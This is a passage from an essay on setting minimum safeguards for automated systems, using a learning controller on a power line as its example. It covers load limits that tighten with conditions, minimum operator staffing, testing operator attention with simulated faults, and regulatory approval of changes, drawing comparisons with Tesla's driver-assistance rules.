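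This is a serious objection to a floor that engineers choose as a rare worst case. The remedy is to choose a floor at which the line could safely run every day, because it probably will. Defaults can also help, as with the Tesla offset that returns to zero. The controller could start each day at 800 megawatts, and the operator would have to give a reason for going higher.

A fixed limit also works badly in some conditions. A limit of 850 megawatts wastes capacity on a cold, windy night but is dangerous on a hot day when a neighbouring line is out of service. A floor can instead tighten as conditions worsen. For example, the company could limit the load to 850 megawatts or to 100 megawatts below the estimated failure point, whichever is lower. The line could carry 850 megawatts on an ordinary day, 800 when the failure point is 900, and 750 when it is 850. US regulators already require grid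 companies to adjust line ratings for air temperature.

A floor of this kind depends on the estimate, so the learning controller shouldn't be able to change the estimate. If the estimate came from operating records, months without an outage could make the line look stronger than it is, and the floor would shift with the load. The fixed maximum of 850 limits the harm from an estimate that is too high, but gives up some capacity on cold nights. That seems a good trade to start with, and the company could raise the maximum after checking the estimate against measurements of the wires.

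### Floors for staffing, monitoring and approval

The company also needs a minimum number of operators, such as enough to run every desk by hand, because limiting the load does not ensure that anyone can take over when the controller fails. In the earlier two-desk example, this rule would have kept the second operator. It would also be expensive, and the US dispute over two-person train crews shows how hard it is to prove that the extra person prevents accidents.

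A minimum monitoring requirement is cheaper but easier to meet without paying attention, as the Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel. Airport security tests attention more directly by inserting images of weapons into the scans that staff check. A grid company could similarly add simulated faults to the operator's display, without affecting the line, and return the load to 800 megawatts if she caught too few. This would test whether she notices problems, not just whether she opens the screen, although she might learn to recognise the simulated faults.

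Floors also need protection against changes by the people who set them. European vehicle regulation requires an authority to check changes to a system like Tesla's before drivers get them, whereas nobody in the United States approves driver-assistance software in advance. Prior approval delays useful changes as well as harmful ones. A company could reduce that delay by letting engineers raise a floor immediately and requiring outside approval only to lower it.

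Regulatory approval is an incomplete safeguard, because regulators can also loosen limits over time. An exception they negotiated with one company could become the limit for all manufacturers. According to Traficom, if the Commission authorises the exemption for Tesla's system, it must then adapt the general rules, and the same technology would be open to all manufacturers after about two years.

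Small changes are especially hard to refuse. If a grid company asks each year to raise a power line's limit by 1 percent, each request looks modest compared with the previous year's limit, but after six years a limit of 850 megawatts has become 902, above the load at which the line fails on a hot day. Reviewers would be more likely to notice the problem if they compared each request with the original 850 and with a new measurement of the failure point.
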